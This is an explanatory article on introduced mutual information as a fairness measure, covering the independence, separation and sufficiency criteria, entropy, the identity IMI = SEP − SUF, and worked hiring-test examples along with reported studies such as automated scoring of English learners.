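# Introduced mutual information: measuring how much dependence on a protected attribute a model adds to its labels

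## Labels, predictions, protected attributes and mutual information

Introduced mutual information is a statistical measure used to study fairness in machine learning. It compares how strongly a model's predictions depend on a protected attribute, such as sex or race, with how strongly the labels in the training data depend on it. A positive difference means that the model has added dependence, and a negative one means that it has removed some. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (Ashurst, Carey and colleagues, 2022) defines the measure in an appendix, building on three earlier fairness criteria and a few existing definitions from information theory, the branch of mathematics that measures uncertainty.

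### A hiring test

A firm might set applicants a test and want a model to predict from their CVs who will pass. For each applicant, A is the protected attribute, here sex. Y is the label, which records the actual outcome as 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Ŷ, read "Y-hat", is the model's prediction of Y. The firm trains the model on past applicants' CVs and results, then applies it to new applicants. Even if sex is left out of the model's inputs, Ŷ can still depend on it, because degree subjects, hobbies and gaps in employment all differ somewhat between men and women, and many such weak clues together can predict an applicant's sex well.

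Suppose the firm has records of 100 applicants, half of them men (the figures are invented for illustration):

| | Passed (Y = 1) | Failed (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Women | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Suppose also that the model predicts a pass for 40 of the men and 20 of the women. The pass rates for men and women are 60 and 40 per cent in the labels and 80 and 40 per cent in the predictions, so the gap grows from 20 points to 40. Someone who saw only the predictions could not tell how much of that gap the model had copied from the labels and how much it had added.

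The distinction matters mainly because the two parts call for different remedies. The inherited part comes from whatever made the test results differ, perhaps schooling or the test itself, and retraining the model won't change those results. The added part comes from choices in building the model, such as its input features or its loss function (the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise). Ashurst and colleagues observe that a perfectly accurate predictor adds nothing, because its predictions are the same as the labels. Added dependence therefore looks avoidable, at least in principle. But if the test was unfair to women, a model that adds no dependence still reproduces that unfairness in full.

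### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria of fairness. In the chapter *Classification* of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reduce them to three basic kinds, each a statement that two variables are independent. Two variables X and Z are independent, written X ⊥ Z, when learning one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. They are conditionally independent given W, written X ⊥ Z | W, when this holds among cases that share a value of W.

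The fairness criterion called independence requires the prediction Ŷ to be statistically independent of the protected attribute A, written Ŷ ⊥ A. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means that the rate of "yes" is the same in every group. A model that predicts a pass for 25 of the 50 men and 25 of the 50 women satisfies independence, while the model that predicts a pass for 40 men and 20 women violates it.

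Separation requires Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, which means that among people with the same actual outcome, the prediction does not depend on the group. With two outcomes, this means equal error rates across groups. For example, a model satisfies separation if it predicts a pass for 80 per cent of the applicants who pass and 20 per cent of those who fail, whatever their sex. Predicting a pass for 28 of the 30 men who pass but only 14 of the 20 women who pass would violate it.

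Sufficiency requires Y ⊥ A | Ŷ, meaning that among people with the same prediction, the actual outcome does not depend on the group. A given prediction is then equally reliable for both groups. Suppose a model predicts that 40 men and 20 women will pass, and 28 of those men and 14 of those women do, which is 70 per cent in both groups. If 2 of the 10 men and 6 of the 30 women predicted to fail also pass, which is 20 per cent in both groups, the model satisfies sufficiency. It would violate sufficiency if all the men predicted to pass did so but only 80 per cent of the women predicted to pass did.

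The 40-and-20 model that doubled the gap in pass rates satisfies sufficiency but violates separation. So a prediction can mean the same thing for men and women even when the gap between the two groups is larger in the predictions than in the labels.

People disagree about which criterion a model should satisfy. Hertweck and Räz (2021), in *Gradual (In)Compatibility of Fairness Criteria*, recount the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the probability that a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared defendants with the same rearrest outcome and reported that the tool's predictions differed by race, which violates separation. The developer replied that the scores were equally accurate for black and white defendants, a version of sufficiency. Both claims were correct. Independence also has a weakness. Barocas and colleagues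 give the example of a company that hires from two groups at the same rate but chooses carefully from one and carelessly from the other. This satisfies independence, but the company hires more unqualified people from the second group, and that group builds up a poor track record.

### Entropy and mutual information

Each of the three criteria is either met or not, and real models almost never meet one exactly. Information theory provides a way to measure how far a model is from meeting each one.

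It starts from entropy, the uncertainty in a variable X:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over the values of X, and the base-2 logarithm makes the unit the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty that remains in X once Z is known:

H(X|Z) = −Σ p(x,z) log₂ p(x|z)

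(The appendix by Ashurst and colleagues prints this formula without its minus sign. Their proofs do not rely on the misprint.) Mutual information is the difference between the two, the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning Z:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = Σ p(x,z) log₂ ( p(x,z) / (p(x) p(z)) )

The right-hand form compares the actual probability of each combination with the probability it would have if X and Z were independent. Mutual information is symmetric, so one learns as much about X from Z as about Z from X. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when X and Z are independent.

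The hiring table has four combinations of sex and result, with probabilities 0.30, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.30. Half of the applicants are men and half of all applicants pass, so under independence each combination would have probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The four terms of the sum are:

- men who passed: 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.25) = 0.0789
- men who failed: 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.25) = −0.0644
- women who passed: 0.20 × log₂(0.20/0.25) = −0.0644
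- women who failed: 0.30 × log₂(0.30/0.25) = 0.0789

They add up to I(Y;A) = 0.0290 bits, and calculating from the entropies gives the same answer. Before the result is known, an applicant is equally likely to be a man or a woman, so the uncertainty about sex is 1 bit. Among those who passed, 60 per cent are men, which leaves 0.971 bits, and the same amount remains among those who failed. The difference is 0.029 bits, or about 3 per cent of the uncertainty about sex.

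For small gaps in pass rates, mutual information grows roughly with the square of the gap, so its values can look small to readers used to differences in rates. Here a gap of 20 points gives only three per cent. Halving the gap, to pass rates of 55 and 45 per cent, would cut the mutual information to about 0.007 bits, a quarter as much.

Differences in rates work well with two groups and two outcomes. With more groups, rates have to be compared pair by pair, and Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) point out in *MIFair* that the number of comparisons grows quickly. Mutual information remains a single number. It also reflects more than differences in averages. Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) warn in *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* that criteria based on averages can miss groups whose scores have different spreads, a difference that can still do harm.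 If women's scores cluster around the middle while men's scores reach both extremes, the means can be equal, but the mutual information will still be positive.

Separation and sufficiency need a conditional version:

I(X;Z|W) = H(X|W) − H(X|Z,W)

The conditional mutual information between X and Z given W is the mutual information between X and Z among people who share a value of W, averaged over the values of W and weighted by how common each value is. It is zero exactly when X and Z are conditionally independent given W.

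### The chain rule and the data-processing inequality

Later results about introduced mutual information rest on two general facts. The chain rule splits the information that two variables jointly carry about another one:

I(A;Y,Ŷ) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y)

Someone guessing an applicant's sex from both the test result and the prediction gets some information from the result, plus whatever the prediction adds once the result is known. If the guesser sees the prediction first, the two contributions usually change, but their total stays the same because the guesser ends up with the same two facts.

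The data-processing inequality concerns variables in a line. If Ŷ depends on A only through Y, so that Ŷ ⊥ A | Y, then

I(Ŷ;A) ≤ I(Y;A)

Anyone who has Y could produce Ŷ, including any random noise in it, without knowing A, so Ŷ cannot contain information about A that was missing from Y. Processing can lose information about A, but a reversible step loses none. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on information theory use the data processing inequality to prove that a one-to-one relabelling of a variable leaves its mutual information with any other variable unchanged. For example, it makes no difference whether a firm codes its results as 1 and 0 or as "pass" and "fail".

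Predictions can depend on sex more than labels do. The inequality rules this out only for models that satisfy separation, and most do not. A model computes its predictions from people's features, not their labels, so the inequality guarantees only that predictions carry no more information about sex than the features do. A full CV may reveal far more about an applicant's sex than one test result does, so a model that uses the CV can add dependence beyond what the labels contain.

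By the same reasoning, if a firm turns a predicted probability into a pass or fail decision by applying one cut-off to everyone, the decision cannot carry more information about sex than the probability did.

### From criteria to quantities

Each criterion now becomes an amount of information that is zero exactly when the criterion holds:

- IND = I(Ŷ;A), the independence gap, is the dependence between prediction and attribute.
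- SEP = I(Ŷ;A|Y), the separation gap, is the dependence between them among people with the same label.
- SUF = I(Y;A|Ŷ), the sufficiency gap, is the dependence between label and attribute among people with the same prediction.

The legacy, LEG = I(Y;A), depends only on the state of the world when someone collects the data, which is why Hertweck and Räz chose the name. It involves no prediction, so changing the model does not change it. In the hiring case, it is the 0.0290 bits calculated above.

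Three models for the same 100 applicants show how the gaps behave. The numbers in brackets are the people whose predicted pass came true.

| Model | Men predicted to pass | Women predicted to pass | IND | SEP | SUF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 25 (25) | 25 (20) | 0 | 0.0790 | 0.1080 |
| Equal errors | 28 (24) | 22 (16) | 0.0104 | 0 | 0.0186 |
| Equal reliability | 40 (28) | 20 (14) | 0.1245 | 0.0955 | 0 |

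The equal-errors model satisfies separation, so its IND is below the legacy, as the data-processing inequality requires. The equal-reliability model has an IND more than four times the legacy. The equal-rates model has an IND of zero, but only because it makes different mistakes about men and women. Every man it predicts will pass does pass, but a fifth of the women it predicts will pass do not. The 5 applicants who pass despite a predicted fail are all men.

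Small positive values on these scales are harder to interpret than zero. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (Xu, 2026) gives a bound that helps for SEP. It applies to any bounded numerical function of the prediction and any bounded numerical function of the attribute, each adjusted to average zero among people with the same label. The absolute covariance between the two functions within each label, averaged over labels, is at most √(2·SEP) times the product of their largest absolute values, with SEP in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). This bound is useful when SEP is near zero but weakens quickly as SEP grows. A SEP of 0.005 nats limits the average covariance to 0.1 times that product, while for the equal-reliability model the limit is about 0.36 times the product.

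### From a training penalty to degrees of fairness

Researchers studying testing and hiring began trying to measure the fairness of predictions more than fifty years ago. Steinberg and colleagues note that some of the early measures used correlations between score, outcome and group, and that these are relaxed versions of the three criteria if the variables are jointly normal. Mutual information does not require that assumption.

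Mutual information was first used in this area to train classifiers. In 2011 Toshihiro Kamishima, Shotaro Akaho and Jun Sakuma proposed adding a penalty to a classifier's objective that grows with the dependence between its predictions and a sensitive feature. *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer* (Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues, 2012) gives a fuller version and calls the penalised quantity the prejudice index. This index is the same quantity as IND, measured in nats. The paper also replaces an approximation from the 2011 version that had worked badly.

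The paper opens with an example of the problem that introduced mutual information addresses. In a set of American census records, about 30 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women had high incomes, a gap of 0.19. Toon Calders and Sicco Verwer had trained a simple classifier on the data, and its predictions widened the gap to about 0.34. When sex was left out of the inputs, the gap was still 0.28. Kamishima and colleagues proposed an index for comparing the model with its data, the Hellinger distance between the joint distribution of class and sex in the sample and the one that the model produces. However, this distance could not measure added dependence, because it has no sign and is the same whether a model strengthens the link between sex and income or weakens it by a comparable amount.

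In 2018 AmirEmad Ghassami, Sajad Khodadadian and Negar Kiyavash used the information-theoretic form of separation to search for accurate predictors that violate it only slightly. In 2020 Steinberg and colleagues put all three criteria into this form, for continuous scores and for any predictor, including human judgement. They divided each quantity by its largest possible value, so that IND, for example, became IND/H(A), which runs from 0 to 1. In 2021 *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* used the chain rule to link the three gaps and the legacy in one equation, but for a different problem, in which the environment a data point comes from replaces the protected attribute.

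Hertweck and Räz used the quantities to define degrees of fairness. A model satisfies independence to degree d if IND is at most d, and degrees of separation and sufficiency are defined the same way. They asked whether criteria that cannot all hold perfectly might still improve together, and their experiments confirmed this for independence and separation. They acknowledged that nobody has settled what a value between the extremes means morally. A few months later, Ashurst and colleagues adopted their terms and subtracted LEG from IND.

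Most later work has continued to treat the criteria one at a time. Xu penalises SEP during training. Monnier and colleagues let the developer choose which criterion to penalise, and caution that raw mutual information values for different notions of fairness are not generally on the same scale. Subtracting LEG from IND is better justified than most such comparisons, because both terms measure information about the same attribute in bits and neither can exceed H(A).

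## The binary case: introduced total variation

The body of the paper by Ashurst and colleagues uses the gap between two groups' averages, which is simpler than mutual information and easier to interpret. The results that link this gap to separation and sufficiency have counterparts for mutual information. However, the gap fails in a case that mutual information handles correctly.

### Average and introduced total variation

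The protected attribute may have many values, but the comparison uses two of them, a baseline group a₀ and a marginalised group a₁. For any numerical variable V, the average total variation is the difference between the two group means:

ATV(V) = E(V | A = a₁) − E(V | A = a₀)

Introduced total variation is the growth in the size of that gap from labels to predictions:

ITV = |ATV(Ŷ)| − |ATV(Y)|

ITV is positive when the model introduces variation, negative when it reduces variation, and zero when it reproduces the existing variation. In the earlier example, with men as the baseline, ATV(Y) = 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. The equal-reliability model has ATV(Ŷ) = 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, so its ITV is 0.2.

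The absolute values discard the direction of the gap. A model that predicted a pass for 40 per cent of men and 60 per cent of women would have an ITV of zero, even though the disadvantaged group had changed.

The name is also easy to misread. In probability theory, the total variation distance between two distributions is half the summed absolute difference between their probabilities, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. ATV is a difference of means. Yeom and Tschantz (2018) point out in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* that the two agree in size when the outcome is 0 or 1. For other outcomes, they can differ widely. Suppose every woman gets a score of 0.5, while half the men get 0.2 and the other half 0.8. ATV is then 0, but the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible value, because no man has the same score as any woman.

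A lemma in *To Split or Not to Split* (2020) implies that, for scores between 0 and 1, the difference of means is never larger than the total variation distance. So a large ATV always reflects a large difference between the distributions.

### A hiring test with one input

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate ITV with a hiring test where the model knows only whether an applicant's degree is in maths or statistics. Among the men, 80 per cent have maths degrees and 20 per cent have statistics degrees. Among the women it is the other way round. Of the maths graduates, 51 per cent pass the test, against 49 per cent of the statistics graduates, and sex affects the result only through the choice of degree. The pass rates are therefore:

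- men: 0.8 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 0.506
- women: 0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.49 = 0.494

The gap in the labels is 0.012, or just over one percentage point.

Suppose first that the developer trains the model to minimise squared error. The best prediction for each applicant is then the pass rate for their degree, 0.51 or 0.49. Averaging these predictions over the men and over the women gives the same two sums as above, so the gap in the predictions is also 0.012 and ITV is zero.

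Now suppose the developer uses zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The best strategy is always to predict the more likely outcome, so the model predicts a pass for every maths graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate. It therefore predicts a pass for 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. The gap is 0.6, so ITV = 0.6 − 0.012 = 0.588.

This large increase comes with almost no gain in accuracy. If there are as many women as men, half of all applicants pass, so a model that predicted a pass for everyone would be right 50 per cent of the time and have no gap. The model that uses degrees is right 51 per cent of the time.

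Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a starker example, in which the model's only input is each applicant's sex. A company has hired 49 per cent of its female applicants and 51 per cent of its male ones. The best prediction is 0.49 for every woman and 0.51 for every man, so a cut-off at 0.5 rejects all the women and accepts all the men. Plecko and Bareinboim split the final gap of 100 percentage points into 2 points inherited from past outcomes and 98 produced by the cut-off. They add that a cut-off can also shrink a gap. If the scores were 0.6 for women and 0.9 for men, the same cut-off would accept everyone.

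### Separation rules out a positive ITV

In the zero-one case, the model violates separation because men who pass are much more likely than women who pass to have a maths degree, and so to get a favourable prediction. Ashurst and colleagues prove that a model that satisfies separation cannot have a positive ITV if the label is 0 or 1 and the prediction lies between 0 and 1. The proof has four steps.

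1. Split each group's mean prediction by label. For either group a, E(Ŷ|a) = Σ P(Y=y|a) E(Ŷ|a, Y=y), where the sum runs over the label values y. This holds for any model.

2. Apply separation. Among people with the same label, the prediction does not depend on the group, so E(Ŷ|a, Y=y) is the same number for both groups. Call it e_y. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's gives ATV(Ŷ) = Σ [P(Y=y|a₁) − P(Y=y|a₀)] e_y.

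3. Use the fact that the label is binary. The mean of a 0/1 variable is the probability of a 1, so the bracket for y = 1 equals ATV(Y). The two probabilities in each group add up to one, so the bracket for y = 0 equals −ATV(Y). Hence ATV(Ŷ) = ATV(Y) × (e₁ − e₀).

4. Use the range of the predictions. Both e₁ and e₀ lie between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1. Therefore |ATV(Ŷ)| ≤ |ATV(Y)|, which means that ITV ≤ 0.

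The equation in step 3 gives the exact size of the new gap. For yes-or-no predictions, e₁ is the share of passing applicants whom the model predicts to pass, and e₀ is the share of failing applicants whom it predicts to pass. The equal-errors model from the earlier example has e₁ = 0.8 and e₀ = 0.2, so e₁ − e₀ = 0.6. Multiplying the label gap of 0.2 by 0.6 gives 0.12, which matches the model's predicted pass rates of 56 per cent for men and 44 per cent for women. Under separation, a less accurate model has a smaller gap because its predictions depend less on the label.

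The separation result has precedents. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) proved it for yes-or-no classifiers trained on features that have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same label. They used it to argue that training for separation does not make the gap in positive predictions larger than the gap in the labels.

### Sufficiency rules out a negative ITV

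Sufficiency is separation with Y and Ŷ exchanged, so exchanging them throughout the proof gives a mirror result. The prediction must now be 0 or 1, while the label may lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Step 3 becomes

ATV(Y) = ATV(Ŷ) × (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ is the mean label among people with a prediction of 1, and r₀ is the mean label among people with a prediction of 0. The factor again lies between −1 and 1, so the gap in the labels cannot exceed the gap in the predictions, and ITV ≥ 0.

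For the equal-reliability model, r₁ is 0.7 and r₀ is 0.2. The factor is 0.5, so the gap in the predictions must be 0.4, twice the 0.2 gap in the labels. Here a less accurate model has a larger gap. When the predictions are only weakly related to the outcome, r₁ and r₀ are close together, so the gap in the predictions must be wide to match the gap in the labels.

Yeom and Tschantz show that if every outcome occurs in both groups, some model satisfies sufficiency with a gap arbitrarily close to 1. In their construction, the prediction almost perfectly matches group membership. With the 100 applicants' pass rates of 60 and 40 per cent, a model could predict a pass for 95 per cent of men and 5 per cent of women. It would satisfy sufficiency if, in both groups, about 61 per cent of those predicted to pass and about 39 per cent of those predicted to fail actually passed. The gap would grow from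 0.2 in the actual pass rates to 0.9 in the predictions. They therefore regard sufficiency as no protection against a widened gap.

The mirror result requires yes-or-no predictions. In the example with two degrees, the squared-error model could report 0.505 and 0.495 instead of 0.51 and 0.49. The score would still reveal the degree and nothing more, so sufficiency would still hold, but the gap would halve to 0.006 and ITV would be −0.006. Mutual information would not change, since this only relabels the two predictions.

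When both label and prediction are binary, the two equations also show why separation and sufficiency conflict. If a model satisfies both and the groups' pass rates differ, the two factors must multiply to 1. Neither factor can exceed 1 in absolute value, so both are 1 or both are −1, and the predictions must be all correct or all wrong. Zhao and colleagues credit Alexandra Chouldechova with showing in 2017 that an imperfect binary classifier cannot satisfy both criteria when the groups' pass rates differ.

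### The converses fail

An ITV of zero or less does not imply separation. The squared-error model in the degree example has an ITV of zero, but among the applicants who pass, about 81 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women get the higher score. An ITV of zero or more does not imply sufficiency either. If a model is right about all 50 women in the earlier example and predicts a pass for 40 men, including all 30 who pass, its ITV is 0.2. Every woman predicted to pass does so, but only 30 of the 40 men do.

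Yeom and Tschantz give an example that violates both criteria. Half of each group has a label of 1, and the model predicts the correct label for everyone in one group and the wrong label for everyone in the other. Half of each group still gets a positive prediction, so both gaps and ITV are zero.

Something similar happens with real data. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) propose a measure of amplification. For two groups and one yes-or-no outcome, it equals half the growth in the gap, counted as negative if the gap shrinks or reverses. They applied it to the COMPAS risk scores for two racial groups. The measure was close to zero at almost every cut-off, but at all realistic cut-offs the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders classed as high risk, differed greatly between the groups. They conclude that, in predicting risk, a lack of amplification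 is no evidence that a model is fair.

### A third label value breaks the separation result

Ashurst and colleagues state the separation result only for binary labels, and a small example shows that the restriction is necessary. Suppose the test has three grades, 0, 1 and 2. Every woman gets a 1, while half the men get 0 and the other half get 2. Let Ŷ be 1 if the grade is 1, and 0 otherwise. Such a flag makes sense when the middle value is desirable, as with blood pressure.

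Ŷ depends on nothing except Y, so separation holds. The mean grade is 1 in both groups, so ATV(Y) = 0. But Ŷ is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man, so ATV(Ŷ) = 1. ITV is therefore 1, the largest value possible for predictions between 0 and 1, even though the model satisfies separation.

The proof fails at step 3 because ATV(Y) determines the whole difference between the groups' label distributions only when there are two label values. With three values, the brackets in step 2 are −½, 1 and −½ (women minus men). They cancel when weighted by the grades 0, 1 and 2, which is why the means are equal, but not when weighted by the predictions 0, 1 and 0. The proof still fails if the grades are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, or if the groups are less extreme. For example, if the grades 0, 1 and 2 go to 10, 80 and 10 per cent of women and to 40, 20 and 40 per cent of men, the means are still equal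 and ITV is 0.6.

So the fault lies in comparing means. The men's and women's grades were completely different from the start, and the model turned a difference that the means had missed into one that they register. Yeom and Tschantz avoid the problem by using the total variation distance. They prove that under separation the distance between the groups' predictions is at most the distance between their labels, however many values the label has, assuming that the labels accurately record what they are meant to measure. The argument starts from the same sum as step 2, with the probability of each prediction in place of its mean:

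½ Σ_ŷ | Σ_y P(ŷ|y) [P(y|a₁) − P(y|a₀)] | ≤ ½ Σ_y | P(y|a₁) − P(y|a₀) |

The left side is the distance between the predictions, and the right side is the distance between the labels. The inequality holds because the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values, and the probabilities P(ŷ|y) add to one over all predictions. In the three-grade example, both distances are 1, so the model has added nothing.

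The data-processing inequality gives mutual information the same guarantee under separation, for any number of groups.

### Automated scoring of English learners

Differences between gaps are still used where outcomes are binary or nearly so. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used two such differences to test whether automated scoring widens the gap between pupils still learning English and other pupils. The data came from the California Science Test, in which human raters score eighth-grade pupils' short written answers 0, 1 or 2.

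Their main measure, BiasAmp, compares the gap in the model's scores with the gap in the human scores, where the gap is the share of other pupils who get the top score minus the share of English learners who do. It adapts Wang and Russakovsky's measure but leaves out the halving. It equals ITV for the yes-or-no outcome "top score" if the other pupils get the top score more often in both sets of scores. BiasAmp doesn't take absolute values, so a model that reversed the gap would get a negative result, whereas ITV could be zero. The second measure makes the same comparison with mean scores.

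Answers from English learners made up about 14 per cent of the data, and few of them earned the top score. To study this scarcity while keeping enough answers for testing, Wang and colleagues chose five questions with roughly 200,000 answers each. They set aside 70 per cent of the answers for training but used only 1 per cent of those, or about 1,400 per question. They trained BERT, a small language model, to score the answers, and repeated the training with ten random seeds.

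BiasAmp was positive for all five questions, ranging from 0.0073 to 0.0156 with an average of 0.0119. The model therefore widened the gap in top scores by about one percentage point on average, or by 3.4 to 9.0 per cent of the existing gap. All five results were statistically significant (p < 0.01), so random initialisation is unlikely to explain them. The evidence from mean scores is less consistent. On one question, the gap in mean scores grew by only 0.0032 points, with a standard deviation of 0.0092 across the ten runs.

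Wang and colleagues also express BiasAmp in terms of the model's errors. In any group, the predicted rate of top scores exceeds the true rate by the share of pupils who wrongly get a top score minus the share who wrongly miss one. The gap therefore widens if the model gives more undeserved top scores to other pupils or withholds more deserved ones from English learners. They attribute the widening to English learners writing few top-scoring answers, since training minimises the average error, which those answers hardly affect.

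As a remedy, they had the language model GPT-4o rewrite the content of top-scoring answers by other pupils in the style of English learners. A second model filtered out rewrites that did not resemble real pupils' work. Adding 20 of these synthetic answers to the training data lowered BiasAmp on four of the five questions, with little change in accuracy:

| Question | BiasAmp before | With 20 synthetic answers | With 20 more real answers |
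|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0097 | −0.0014 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.0132 | 0.0097 | 0.0088 |
| 3 | 0.0073 | 0.0031 | 0.0034 |
| 4 | 0.0156 | 0.0170 | 0.0170 |
| 5 | 0.0135 | 0.0050 | 0.0131 |

On question 4, BiasAmp rose slightly, and adding 20 more real top-scoring answers by English learners did no better. Wang and colleagues call the improvement on question 3 statistically inconclusive.

They take the value of −0.0014 on question 1 to mean that the model no longer underrates top-scoring English learners, but their own breakdown into errors doesn't support this. If the model wrongly denied the top score to 3 per cent of English learners and wrongly gave it to another 3 per cent, their overall rate of top scores would be correct, but the first 3 per cent would still be underrated.

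## Introduced mutual information for categorical outputs

ITV requires outcomes that have an average. If a careers service uses a model to suggest one of eight occupations to each school leaver, for example, there is no average occupation to compare between ethnic groups. Mutual information uses only the probability of each combination of group and outcome, so it works for any set of categories.

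### Definition and exact identity

Ashurst and colleagues define introduced mutual information as the independence gap minus the legacy:

IMI = I(Ŷ;A) − I(Y;A) = IND − LEG

A positive IMI means that the model has added dependence on the attribute. For a given set of labels, IMI ranges from −LEG, when the predictions are independent of the attribute, to H(A) − LEG, when they determine it completely. For the 100 applicants in the earlier example, the range is −0.029 to 0.971 bits.

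Ashurst and colleagues then prove that IMI is also the difference between the separation gap and the sufficiency gap:

IMI = SEP − SUF

The proof applies the chain rule to I(A;Y,Ŷ) in two orders. Taking the label first gives

I(A;Y,Ŷ) = I(A;Y) + I(A;Ŷ|Y) = LEG + SEP

Taking the prediction first gives

I(A;Y,Ŷ) = I(A;Ŷ) + I(A;Y|Ŷ) = IND + SUF

The total is the same in either order, so LEG + SEP = IND + SUF. Moving LEG to the right and SUF to the left gives the identity. The three models for the 100 applicants confirm it:

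| Model | LEG + SEP | IND + SUF | IMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 0.1080 | 0.1080 | −0.0290 |
| Equal errors | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | −0.0186 |
| Equal reliability | 0.1245 | 0.1245 | 0.0955 |

SEP is the information about sex that the prediction provides beyond the label, and SUF is the information about sex that the label provides beyond the prediction. IMI is SEP minus SUF. The proof makes no assumptions about the model's accuracy, its training, or the number of values each variable can take.

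Two earlier papers contain the ingredients. Hertweck and Räz split each gap into three terms:

SEP = IND + I(Y;Ŷ|A) − I(Y;Ŷ)

SUF = LEG + I(Y;Ŷ|A) − I(Y;Ŷ)

I(Y;Ŷ) is treated as a measure of accuracy, and I(Y;Ŷ|A) is called the balance. Both terms appear in both equations, so subtracting one equation from the other cancels them and leaves IND − LEG.

*An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* gives the same identity, with the environment in place of A. It also lists the four quantities, in nats, for artificial datasets of coloured digits. In one dataset, the environment affects which digits appear, and the digit affects the label. A model that reported only the digit would have a LEG of 0.0152, an IND of 0.0633, a SEP of 0.0481 and a SUF of zero. In a second dataset, the environment affects the label, and the label affects the digit. LEG and IND then swap values, as do SEP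 and SUF. IMI is 0.0481 nats for the first dataset and −0.0481 for the second, because exchanging label and prediction always reverses its sign.

The identity can also be used to check arithmetic. For a model that outputs only the colour in the first of these datasets, the paper gives an IND of 0.000636 and a SUF of 0.0164, which add up to 0.0170, while LEG and SEP add up to 0.0228. Recalculating IND from the probabilities in the paper gives about 0.0064, ten times the printed value, and the two sums then agree.

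### Bounds from separation and sufficiency

Neither SEP nor SUF can be negative, so the identity immediately gives

−SUF ≤ IMI ≤ SEP

If a model satisfies separation, SEP is zero and IMI cannot be positive. If it satisfies sufficiency, SUF is zero and IMI cannot be negative. These results correspond to the two for ITV, but they don't require the label or prediction to be binary.

These results also cover models that only come close to satisfying separation or sufficiency, whereas the proofs for ITV assume that one of them holds exactly. For example, a model with a SEP of at most 0.005 bits adds at most 0.005 bits of dependence, and a model with a SUF of at most 0.005 bits removes at most that much.

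However, a model can have a large SEP without adding dependence. The equal-rates model has a SEP of 0.079 bits, but its IMI is negative because its SUF is larger.

The three-grade example, which was a counterexample to the separation result for ITV, is not one for IMI. In that example, all the women and none of the men get the middle grade, which the model flags. If the groups are the same size, LEG is 1 bit because the grade determines an applicant's sex, and IND is 1 bit because the flag does too. IMI is therefore zero, whereas ITV was 1. In the milder version, where 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men get the middle grade, LEG and IND are both 0.278 bits, so IMI is again zero.

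### A graded impossibility result

When labels depend on the protected attribute, a model cannot satisfy both independence and sufficiency. The identity turns this familiar result into a statement about amounts. Since IND + SUF = LEG + SEP, and SEP is never negative,

IND + SUF ≥ LEG

The sum of the two gaps, IND and SUF, is therefore at least as large as the legacy. A model can reduce one gap to zero, but then the other must be at least as large as the legacy. The sum equals the legacy exactly when the model satisfies separation, and in that case lowering IND raises SUF by the same amount.

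Ashurst and colleagues conclude that it is often impossible to satisfy independence and sufficiency even approximately. How much this rules out depends on the legacy, which is only 0.029 bits for the 100 applicants. A model that satisfied separation and predicted a pass for 57 per cent of men and 43 per cent of women could divide the legacy almost evenly, with IND at 0.0142 bits and SUF at 0.0148. Although both values look small, the predicted pass rates for men and women would still differ by 14 percentage points. The gap in the labels is 20 points, so roughly halving the mutual information removes less than a third of it.

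Hamman and Dutta (2024), in *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition*, report all three gaps for trained models. They used the Adult dataset, a collection of American census records, and trained a neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the protected attribute. The legacy was 0.037 bits. They repeated the training with penalties for violating different criteria. Adding up the components that they list gives these values in bits, where small discrepancies come from rounding:

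| Criteria penalised | IND | SEP | SUF | IMI (SEP − SUF) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.012 | 0.001 | 0.025 | −0.024 |
| Separation | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.027 | −0.026 |
| Sufficiency | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.019 | −0.004 |
| Independence and separation | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.028 | −0.028 |
| Sufficiency with either or both of the others | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.037 | −0.037 |

Every model removed dependence, but the one trained with only the sufficiency penalty removed very little. In the last row, adding other penalties to the sufficiency penalty roughly doubled SUF, because SUF must equal the legacy once IND and SEP are zero. A model that gave everyone the same prediction would have exactly these values, so the combined penalties may have made the predictions useless.

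Hamman and Dutta also prove that if independence holds, SUF is at least as large as SEP, and that if sufficiency holds, IND is at least as large as SEP. They use a finer decomposition of the information, but both results follow from the identity alone. Setting IND to zero gives SUF = LEG + SEP, and setting SUF to zero gives IND = LEG + SEP.

### The hiring test in bits

In the hiring test with two degrees, men's and women's pass rates differ by only about one percentage point. If there are equal numbers of men and women, knowing the test result barely helps anyone guess an applicant's sex, and LEG is about 0.0001 bits.

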